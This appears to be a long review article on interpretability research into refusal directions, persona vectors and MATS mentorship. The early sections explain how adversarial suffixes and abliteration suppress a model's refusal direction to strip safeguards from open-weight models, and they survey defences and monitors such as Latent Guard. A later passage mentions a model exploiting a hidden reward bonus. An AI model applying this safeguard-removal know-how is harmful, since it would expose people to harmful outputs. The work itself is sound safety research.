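The direction also helps explain some jailbreaks. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally draw on the request, but with the suffix present they drew on the suffix instead.

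That result came from one suffix in one small model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested four kinds of jailbreak on three models, and all four shifted the activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This is stronger evidence that the direction matters in ordinary use, because the prompts suppressed it without any editing of the model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the finding also holds in languages other than English.

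Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to larger or proprietary models. Most importantly, they cautioned that the name "refusal direction" describes only the effect of adding or erasing the direction. The direction itself might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name.

### More than one direction works

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether the direction is the only one of its kind. They looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction passes both tests. Each region is a cone, built from *N* directions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ at right angles to one another. It contains every mixture

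*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

in which no coefficient *λ* is negative and at least one is positive. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane.

The researchers trained cones of increasing dimension on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and tested 256 random directions from each cone. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. That figure is approximate, because a growing share of the sampled directions worked badly as the dimension rose. In the smallest Gemma model, performance dropped noticeably beyond four dimensions, while larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

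Erasing any one of several directions can stop the same behaviour. Suppose a model writes formally whenever its two activations add up to more than 1, and a letter to a judge produces (0.8, 0.8). Erasing the first number leaves a total of 0.8, so the letter comes out informal. Erasing the second, or any mixture of the two in positive proportions, also makes it informal. A note to a friend produces (0, 0), and adding 1.2 to either number makes it formal. Each number passes the causal tests for being necessary and sufficient, although the model uses both. Refusal may not work this way, but the example shows that a direction can pass both tests without being the only one involved.

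Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased a direction perpendicular to the original one, the original also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction not change the strength of the other at any layer. They found several directions that met this condition and still influenced refusal, though each generally had a weaker effect than the one before. In the smallest Gemma model, erasing four or more of them together had a greater effect than erasing the original direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the mechanism.

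A search that rewards any direction for producing refusals could find directions that the model never uses. To check, the team trained suffixes to suppress the first independent direction, and these bypassed refusal 36% of the time. Inputs can therefore affect that direction, but because the team designed the suffixes to do this, it remains unclear how much the direction matters for ordinary requests. The team also acknowledges that it trained every direction towards the same target answers, which may have hidden more varied mechanisms.

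### Does the direction stand for harm or for refusal?

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so an average over each set mixes whether the request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by looking at harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

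The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template that follows it. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for other accepted requests by the end of the template. When it refused a harmless request, its activations first resembled those for other harmless requests, then those for other refused requests. This fits an observation that had prompted the study, that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens are missing.

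Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier point. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the usual test can't distinguish them.

To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model, such as one for a cake recipe, and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No" for the cake recipe. When they added the harmfulness direction, it tended to switch to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous. When they added the refusal direction, it generally still answered "No". In their example of a request about a bomb, where the model normally answers "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the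 answer to "No". The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever the question is.

The team also posted *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on a forum, where a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, because a model that truly refused would decline to answer. The reader thought this might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction's name mainly describes its function, and that it may act shallowly by bringing out typical refusal words. The researcher expected that a model free to answer in its own words would sometimes decline and sometimes give an answer amounting to "No".

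This partly settles what the 2024 direction represents. Arditi's team extracted it at the template tokens, where Zhao's team found that activations reflect the decision to refuse. The name "refusal direction" therefore seems apt, as long as it doesn't imply a judgement about harm.

The separation also helps with detecting jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, that uses the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the task. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the team fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

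### Eleven ways to say no

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger, such as lacking the information or ability to answer, or being asked a question that treats them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, two concerned the model's abilities, two concerned requests that were too vague or too open-ended to answer, and one consisted of mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

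In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions calculated from different samples of the same kind of request usually had a similarity above 0.95, so random sampling of requests doesn't explain the differences. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Yet the directions had similar effects when the researchers added them. The test set contained 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Gemma refused at least 92% of each group when steered with any of the eleven directions. Llama 3 and Qwen mostly behaved the same way. The main exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left the refusal rate at about 50%.

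When a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions are hard to see, so these figures may overstate how similar the directions are. The researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths, where refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, although some directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

The directions did differ in how they made the model refuse. The "humanizing" direction, from questions that treat the model as a person, made Gemma explain that it was only an AI. The direction from incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand. In Qwen, most of the directions produced refusals on safety grounds, so the effect on style depends on the model. The team used sparse autoencoders to trace these similarities and differences to a core of features that all eleven kinds share, plus many more that belong to only one or a few.

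Ablating the directions gave different results. The table shows how many harmful requests each model refused before ablation but not after.

| Erased direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mistaken refusals | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

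Most of the individual directions did little here. The paper also reports that erasing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, while the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. This result is hard to reconcile with the table's first row. In the last row, which is clearer, a single direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven kinds removed most refusals in every model.

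### Control and representation

The phrase "mediated by a single direction" in the 2024 paper's title could mean that a single direction is enough to control refusal, or that the model represents refusal as a single direction. The toy model of formal writing fits only the first reading, because changing either number can switch formality on or off, but the model uses both.

The evidence still supports the claim that at least one direction can control most refusals, though the requests used to calculate a direction determine which refusals it covers. Joad and colleagues set out to show that the single-direction account is incomplete, but their mixed direction is among the best evidence for this claim. Researchers still rely on the method. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) selects one refusal direction by the same two tests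 to restore safe behaviour that fine-tuning had weakened.

Later work contradicts the claim that refusal is represented by a single direction. Several independent directions influence refusal, the judgement that a request is harmful has its own direction, and eleven kinds of refusal combine shared and separate features. Arditi's team had left open what the direction means, so these findings correct a common reading of the paper more than its main experiments. The findings on independent directions and kinds of refusal come from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues caution that much larger models may be organised differently.

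### Defences

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that the finding lets people remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that thousands of models altered this way are already online. Researchers have responded with several kinds of defence.

Models can be trained to refuse without the direction. Yu and colleagues erased it during part of the fine-tuning while still rewarding refusals of harmful requests, and recalculated it every few steps as the model changed. The method uses only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, and it made the models more resistant to most jailbreak prompts. It still failed on some prompts that led the model to reply in Italian or very colloquial English. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, erased the direction at random layers and tokens, so that the model had to recover its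 refusal partway through an answer. They report about 95% fewer successful attacks across four model families.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that the refusal signal is concentrated in one direction because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they fine-tuned models on longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline, and give an ethical reason. These models still refused over 90% of harmful requests after ablation. If their explanation is right, the single direction results partly from how developers write refusals, and other training could have produced a different structure.

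Other defences make the direction harder to find. Muhamed and colleagues altered a few little-used parts of the network so that harmful requests also produce a strong decoy signal. Someone looking for the refusal direction will find and erase the decoy instead. The change takes about two minutes on one processor. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal itself. This modestly improved refusal after ablation, by about 2 points in Llama 3 8B and 15 in Gemma 2 9B, but the larger gain came with a greater loss of usefulness. *HARC* (2026) builds on the work on harmfulness. It uses fine-tuning to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together so that a jailbreak can't easily suppress one alone.

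The table shows how models with three of these defences behaved after standard ablation.

| Defence | Model | Measure | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without the direction (Yu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Training without the direction (Yu and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Training without the direction (Yu and colleagues) | Gemma 7B | Harmful answers | 92.8% | 18.8% |
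| Longer refusals (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | Refusals | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Longer refusals (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 3B | Refusals | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Decoys (Muhamed and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers | 85% | 1.8% |

These figures describe an attacker who doesn't adjust to the defence. When Muhamed and colleagues simulated an attacker who did, the share of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B rose to 65% in the worst case with decoys, and to 58% with the best of the trained defences they compared. Both Muhamed and colleagues and Xie and colleagues left out attackers who fine-tune the model, which was a well-known way to undo safety training before anyone found the refusal direction.

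## Can character traits be measured and altered inside a model?

Arditi's team found the refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on two sets of requests. In 2025, Arditi and Runjin Chen, by then Anthropic fellows, used a similar method to find persona vectors, which represent character traits. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations while it writes answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and its average activations while it writes answers that do not.

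Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) focuses on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information). The fellows also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They worked with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used the vectors to watch for changes in a model's personality, counter those changes, and find training data that would cause them.

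### From a description to a vector

A researcher supplies only the name of a trait and a short description. An automated pipeline does the rest:

1. A language model writes opposing instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful, and questions likely to bring out the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another language model scores the answers, and the pipeline discards those that didn't follow their instruction.
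4. For each remaining answer, the pipeline averages the model's activations over all the answer's tokens.
5. At each layer, it takes the difference-in-means, answers with the trait minus answers without it.

The fellows checked that the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to running models. The evil vector made the models write about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information.

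The pipeline fails if a model won't act out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil examples, which left nothing to average. The researchers got a vector from a fine-tuned version that did write them, and that vector still affected the original model.

### Watching for changes

Researchers measure how strongly a trait is present using the projection, which is the inner product of the model's activations with the persona vector. The fellows wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection before the model began its answer. A high projection on the evil vector tended to precede an evil answer, and high projections on the other two vectors tended to precede answers that showed those traits.

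This is a fairly easy test, because some of the prompts openly asked for the trait and the vector may reflect the request itself. Gradual change during a conversation is harder to detect. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a project of MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied such change in three larger models (27 to 70 billion parameters). The team recorded activations while each model played 275 characters, such as an editor and a ghost. The assistant axis is the average activation for the model's usual assistant character minus the average for the other characters.

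The team then simulated thousands of conversations. Anthropic's *assistant axis* post reports that models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Models that had drifted further were more likely to comply with harmful requests, although some characters far from the assistant end still refused. This is better evidence that projections can reveal unplanned changes, but it concerns one general direction rather than the vectors for particular traits.

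### Countering a trait after training or during it

The fellows next built datasets that give a model bad traits. Training on one of them, a set of maths problems with wrong answers, made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate, much as training on insecure code produces emergent misalignment.

"Persona Vectors" tested two ways to limit unwanted traits that a model picks up in training. The first was to subtract the trait's persona vector whenever the trained model ran. This reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The second, preventative steering, was to add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine. With this method, the model largely kept its good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU.

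A later post by the fellows, *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, helps to explain the harm done by subtracting a vector after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its original training, each worded in 20 ways. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more often. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training, strongly enough to reverse this increase, lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Adding the vector during training reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%.

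The fellows suggest that new facts and invented ones are much alike for a model, since both lie outside what it learned before. A vector that suppresses made-up facts may therefore suppress new facts too. Subtracting the vector also changes the activations for every token, including those unrelated to the trait, and later layers use these activations for other purposes.

If that is right, intervening less often should do less damage, and work on the assistant axis supports this. Its method, activation capping, changes a model's activations only when their projection on the axis leaves the normal range. Anthropic reports that capping roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks while preserving benchmark scores.

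### Why does adding a bad trait protect the model?

According to Anthropic, adding the vector during training already supplies the change needed to fit the training data, so the weights don't have to change. Suppose a model's projection on the sycophancy vector is 1, and a projection of 3 would best fit flattering training data. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's own projection from 1 towards 3. If researchers add 2 during training, the total is already 3, so training doesn't push the model's own projection higher. When they remove the vector, the total returns to 1.

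If they add 4 instead, the total is 5, which is too high for the data. Training then pushes the model's own projection down towards −1, and the model ends up less sycophantic than it began. Similarly, the follow-up post reports that preventative steering on harmless medical data lowered the model's scores for sycophancy and hallucination from their usual levels to about zero.

In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues from MATS and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, tested this account. They measured the cosine similarity between the persona vector and the direction in which training pushes the activations. On data full of evil answers, the similarity was 0.012, so training was strengthening the trait. With the evil vector added, it was −0.021, so training was weakening the trait. These values are small, but the push along a random direction was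 close to zero. With each trait's own vector added, the push was negative for all six traits in their main comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, and for evil in three other models. For sycophancy, it was already slightly negative without the vector, so there was nothing to reverse. For a seventh trait, Spanish, the effect on the push disappeared at the standard strength, although the method still blocked the trait.

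They then forced the push along the evil vector to be negative throughout training, without adding anything to the activations. A model that would have scored 90 out of 100 for evil scored 0.5. Forcing the push to be positive made a model trained on ordinary data score 97.7, but also made it much less coherent. The direction of the push can therefore determine whether a model acquires the trait.

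But when the researchers removed this part of the push, the model still became evil, scoring 89.6, so it can evidently learn the trait in other ways. Removing the same part during preventative steering weakened the protection but didn't end it, so the reversed push is only part of the explanation.

Relief from pressure is also only part of the explanation. If the vector merely supplied what the data required, it should make the training answers easier to predict, but it did so only at low strengths. At higher strengths, prediction got worse while protection continued to improve, as in the example where researchers add 4. A random vector of the same size gave almost no protection, which counts against the idea that the model just learns to behave badly whenever something unusual is present.

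### Side effects, and a simpler rival

Preventative steering can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capitals. Without steering, 99.4% of its later output was in capitals. At the steering strength they used for most comparisons, this fell to 50.8%, and stronger settings blocked both the evil answers and the capitals almost completely. The method also did little to reduce hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. This effect was much weaker than in the fellows' experiment with new facts, but the fellows added the vector at every layer, while Grant's team added it at only one.

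Inoculation prompting can have a similar effect without access to activations. Developers add an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training examples and leave it out after training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, along with its own method, which mixes in 5% of specially chosen harmless examples.

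They trained the model on four sets of bad answers, then counted its misaligned answers to general questions and to questions in the same field as the training. A good defence reduces misaligned answers only on the general questions, because the aim is to stop bad behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn its task.

| Training data | Questions | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompt | Chosen examples |
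|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | General | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code | Same field | 51.6% | 51.3% | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | General | 25.3% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 0.8% |
| Legal advice | Same field | 22.7% | 3.9% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | General | 19.8% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Medical advice | Same field | 51.7% | 29.7% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | General | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.9% | 1.3% |
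| Security advice | Same field | 16.8% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 18.2% |

Preventative steering cut general misalignment by 96.6% on average, which independently confirms the fellows' main claim. But it also prevented much of the narrower learning in three of the four fields. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method did no damage on harmless tasks, such as answering questions in Faroese.

Adding the evil vector during training worked much worse in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on maths problems with ordinary training. With the vector added, it stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at the strength used in the table. Inoculation prompting and mixing in randomly chosen harmless examples both preserved the improvement. The vector may do more harm in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own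 attempts, which the vector distorts, whereas in fine-tuning the answers are fixed in advance. The test was small, but companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this is a serious limitation.

Whether steering or prompting works better depends on the set-up. Grant and colleagues matched the two methods by how much they interfered with learning capitals, and found them about equally good at keeping Qwen2.5-7B from becoming evil. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did far better, with an evil score of 0.9 compared with 55.8 for steering. Steering had a clear advantage on models that were already evil. When training on evil data continued, steering lowered the score by 61 points more than unprotected training did, while prompting made almost no difference.

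Prompting may also hide a trait more than prevent it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with this kind of prompting behaved well by default, but a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought out bad behaviour.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat both methods as ways of "explaining away" a trait, so that training doesn't attribute the answers' success to it. They applied the idea to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They planted traits such as overconfidence in the data and found that adding a vector, adding a prompt and penalising the trait in the reward each substantially reduced how much of the trait the model learned.

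### Finding harmful data before training

The fellows' third use needs no training run at all. For each training example, they estimated how far it would move the model along a persona vector. The measure is called projection difference. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give it as

*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y′*)]

Here *v* is the persona vector, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer in the training data, *y′* is the answer the model would give by itself, and *a* stands for the activations.

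The model's own answer matters because training can only teach a model what it doesn't already do. Suppose one training answer has a sycophancy projection of 5 and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 4, a difference of 1. Another training answer has a projection of 3 and the model's own has −1, a difference of 4. The second example should increase the model's sycophancy more than the first, even though its training answer is less sycophantic.

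The fellows tested the measure on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained models on the examples with the highest projection difference, those with the lowest, and a random sample. Models trained on the highest group showed more of the trait than those trained on the random sample, and models trained on the lowest group usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait.

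Some of the examples that a text-only filter had let through looked harmless. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. The measure is more useful than the filter because it catches these examples.

Kowal and colleagues explain why projection difference works despite its simplicity. Influence functions, an older method, use gradients to estimate how each training example changes a model's behaviour. The team showed that projection difference roughly approximates an influence function aimed at the persona vector. The approximation ignores, among other things, how a change made on one input carries over to another, but it takes 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions.

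The shortcut works best when the training data resembles the situations in which the trait would appear. For the evil trait, projection methods beat influence functions on bad medical advice and offensive opinions, but were less reliable on maths mistakes. This is a drawback because people can recognise openly hateful answers as bad training data without a special tool.

Kowal's team tried an even simpler filter on OASST1, another collection of real conversations, using only the projection of the training answer. Training on the full English set raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The filter greatly reduced the amount of training needed, but the evil score was already low without it, at 2.3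 out of 100.

Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of persona vectors to make similar predictions for a large preference dataset. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different features of the model's answers changed, and 58% of the variation in changes tied to particular kinds of prompt.

All these methods assume that some examples contribute more to the trait than others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a case where sycophancy spread through neutral examples. Filtering by activation directions failed in this case, although a similar filter had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work. As with the owl-loving models, there may be no small set of examples whose removal would prevent the trait.

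### Does each trait have its own vector?

The pipeline produces a vector for any description, but this does not guarantee that researchers can use the vector to raise or lower the trait. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, "steerable" if it was weaker but the vector raised it, and "intractable" if neither was true.

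Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits and 24 natural ones, while gpt-oss-20b had 18 and 29. Steering most affected exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy, while helpful traits such as patience barely changed. The test itself partly explains this difference, because a trait that already scores over 70 out of 100 has little room to rise. The researchers did not systematically try subtracting the vectors, so the results don't show whether the natural traits can be lowered.

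Vectors can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues added two at a time to Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. The model showed both traits in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and the two weakened each other in 40. Mutual weakening occurred only when both traits were steerable.

A single name can also cover several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes separate vectors for agreeing with a mistaken user and for genuine agreement. Steering with the first leaves genuine agreement almost unchanged, and neither vector affects how much the model praises the user. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), however, finds that the different kinds of sycophancy share one main direction, so a single vector can raise or lower them all but can't separate them.

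A model should not give way to a user who merely insists, but it should change its answer when the user offers good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the directions for these two responses are aligned, so suppressing one often suppresses the other. How closely they are aligned varies between models and tasks.

Steering a trait that sounds harmless can also have unwanted effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), a model's safety training prevented steering from bringing out openly harmful traits, but steering the model to be more careless or inventive weakened its safeguards. Steering vectors can also make text less coherent, a problem that *Steering at the Source* (2026) reduced by changing only a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

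### What was new, and who uses it?

The fellows built on an existing method. Turner's team had already steered language models using the difference between activations, and Panickssery's team had averaged this difference over many examples and made a vector for sycophancy. The automated pipeline mainly made the method more convenient, but this was important because it let Zeng and colleagues study 53 traits.

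Preventative steering was more original, though it also had a precedent. In 2024, Yu and colleagues erased the refusal direction during fine-tuning so that a model would learn to refuse without it. Both methods change the activations during training to influence what the weights learn, but the fellows added the vector for an unwanted trait so that the model would not acquire that trait. Their most distinctive contribution was probably using the same vector to predict the effect of data before training. This method has held up well where the harmful examples stand out from the rest.

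Other researchers quickly took up the vectors. *VSPO* (2026) builds steering into reinforcement learning to give a model lasting traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that in the open model OLMo-3-7B, the vectors form early in pretraining and still work after later training.

There is much less public evidence that AI companies use persona vectors on their own products. The closest example comes from Anthropic. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a later fellows' project that averages activations over a whole conversation turn, an idea partly motivated by persona vectors. They also mention that Anthropic used contrasting prompts to find relevant internal features for the safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. This technique is related to persona vectors but relies on sparse autoencoders.

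## How much did the mentors' choice of problem matter?

A few senior researchers supervised much of the work behind the five results. Owain Evans co-wrote the papers on the reversal curse and subliminal learning and collaborated on persona vectors. Alex Turner led the work on activation addition and has since supervised several cited projects. Neel Nanda has supervised more than 30 papers by MATS fellows, including the refusal paper. Given these records, a simple explanation for the successes is that a few mentors were unusually good at choosing problems.

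### Defining research taste

Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. Nanda uses the term broadly, for the intuitions behind every open-ended decision in a project, such as which problem to choose, which odd result to follow up and which experiment would convince a sceptic. The blogger agarriga, in *Two rules for good research taste*, limits it to the heuristics scientists use to judge which problems are worth tackling and which papers are worth reading.

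The broad definition is useful as advice but hard to test, because any successful project must have involved some good decisions, and people can always call those taste afterwards. The hypothesis becomes testable if we define research taste more narrowly, as the ability to pick, before results are in, questions whose answers prove important. A mentor without this ability would do no better than someone picking at random from a list of plausible problems.

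A mentor can pick a good question without predicting its answer. Before the experiments in which a model worked out that "City 50337" was Paris, Evans asked various alignment researchers whether models could do this kind of thing. They said no for most of the results the team later obtained, and most of the results surprised Evans too. If anything, this counts slightly in favour of Evans's taste in problems, since researchers who expect an experiment to fail are less likely to run it.

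Taste might be concentrated in a few people because of how researchers learn it. Nanda thinks they learn it mainly from seeing how projects turn out, and feedback on a choice of problem can take months or years. Someone who supervises dozens of projects sees far more outcomes than someone who works on one at a time.

### How the three mentors work

Evans has mentored more than 30 junior safety researchers through MATS and other programs, according to MATS's *Owain Evans*. He looks for subjects that need conceptual work, where people discuss an idea but have not defined it well enough to measure. He does much of this thinking alone with pen and paper, and some by talking with people outside the project.

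In Filan's podcast, Evans describes how this worked for a study of introspection in language models. The team took introspection to mean that a model knows something about itself that it did not get from its training data or the prompt. They trained two different models to predict the behaviour of the first, for instance whether it would continue a list of digits with an odd or an even number. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does after the same training, it may have access to information that the second lacks. The chatbot experiments grew out of the worry about situational awareness in a similar way.

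Turner relies more on regular contact. He and Cloud now run a MATS stream together, in which each fellow has a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with Turner and the team has a weekly lunch in person. In some cohorts, the team has also lifted weights together. A fellow from the activation addition project recalls that Turner encouraged fellows' own ideas, and another fellow valued feeling safe to change direction often. These accounts come from an advertisement for the stream, which is unlikely to include any from unhappy fellows.

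Nanda tests whether applicants can choose a problem themselves. In 2025, applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a problem of their choice in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, with a long list of suggestions available. About 32 then took part in a five-week online phase that ended with a research sprint in pairs, and about eight went on to the 12-week program. Each pair met Nanda for an hour and a half a week. Nanda describes a supervisor's main role as lending fellows research taste while they develop their own, which in practice means helping them pick a problem, recognise a dead end, design a clean experiment and find relevant earlier work. Nanda otherwise expects them to work independently.

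These working methods differ too much for any one style of supervision to explain the results. All three mentors have a clear research agenda, but an agenda can change. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and more interested in methods that help with practical safety problems. So in Nanda's later judgement, some of the problems that earlier fellows worked on were less promising than they had seemed.

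### Who had each idea?

The papers from 2023 and 2024 end with statements of what each author did. The table summarises them.

| Result | Source of the idea | Main experiments | Mentor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Turner | Turner, with fellows and other co-authors | Turner conceived the method, led the team and designed many experiments |
| Out-of-context reasoning | Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo | Tong, Balesni, Korbak and Cooper Stickland | Evans managed the project and was the main writer |
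| Reversal curse | Balesni and Cooper Stickland | Berglund | Evans managed the project and helped to write the paper |
| Refusal direction | Panickssery, then Arditi | Arditi and Obeso | Panickssery advised the initial project; Nanda supervised the later work |

Activation addition fits the hypothesis best. Turner and colleagues credit Turner with the concept. Lisa Thiergart, a fellow, had the idea of adding the vector at different positions in the text, and Ulisse Mini tried the method on other models. Several of the striking examples came from Turner's first hour using the technique, so much of the achievement was thinking to try it. Turner had also predicted in writing that such a method would probably work, and few other mentors' choices have such a record.

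However, Turner chose this problem as a researcher and then did much of the work, so the case is weak evidence of how much a mentor's choice can help fellows. Turner's judgement also didn't always lead to good results. Turner and Kurzeja later tried to steer Gemini, and the team called the result largely negative.

The research on out-of-context reasoning is a better example of fellows working on a mentor's question. In the chatbot paper, Berglund and colleagues credit Evans and Kokotajlo with the key concepts about situational awareness. Meg Tong designed the chatbot test, and Tomasz Korbak designed the experiment in which a model exploited the hidden bonus for answering in German. But Evans was not the only source of the idea. Kokotajlo jointly managed the first half of the project, all the authors contributed to the concepts behind it, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues had already explored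 a related effect.

The reversal curse is much harder to credit to a mentor's choice. Berglund and colleagues say that Mikita Balesni and the fellow Asa Cooper Stickland discovered it while working on the chatbot paper. The two also designed the first version of an experiment on instructions. Llama-1 models that had learned instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" answered new questions correctly more than 80% of the time, but accuracy was below 7% when the instructions put the answer before the question. Lukas Berglund then designed the better-known tests with invented celebrities and real parents.

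Evans did choose the project that made this discovery possible. Someone also had to see that the failure deserved its own paper, which the team was already preparing in August 2023, before it had published the chatbot paper. But recognising that an unexpected result is important counts as taste only in Nanda's broad sense. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure in models they had trained from scratch, and published a few days after Evans's team. Without Evans, the field would probably have learned of the effect at about the same time.

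The history of the refusal paper fits the hypothesis less well. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began by studying the circuit behind refusal, meaning the model components that work together to produce it. According to Nanda, the result that made the paper famous was a fallback that Arditi built from partial results of that study.

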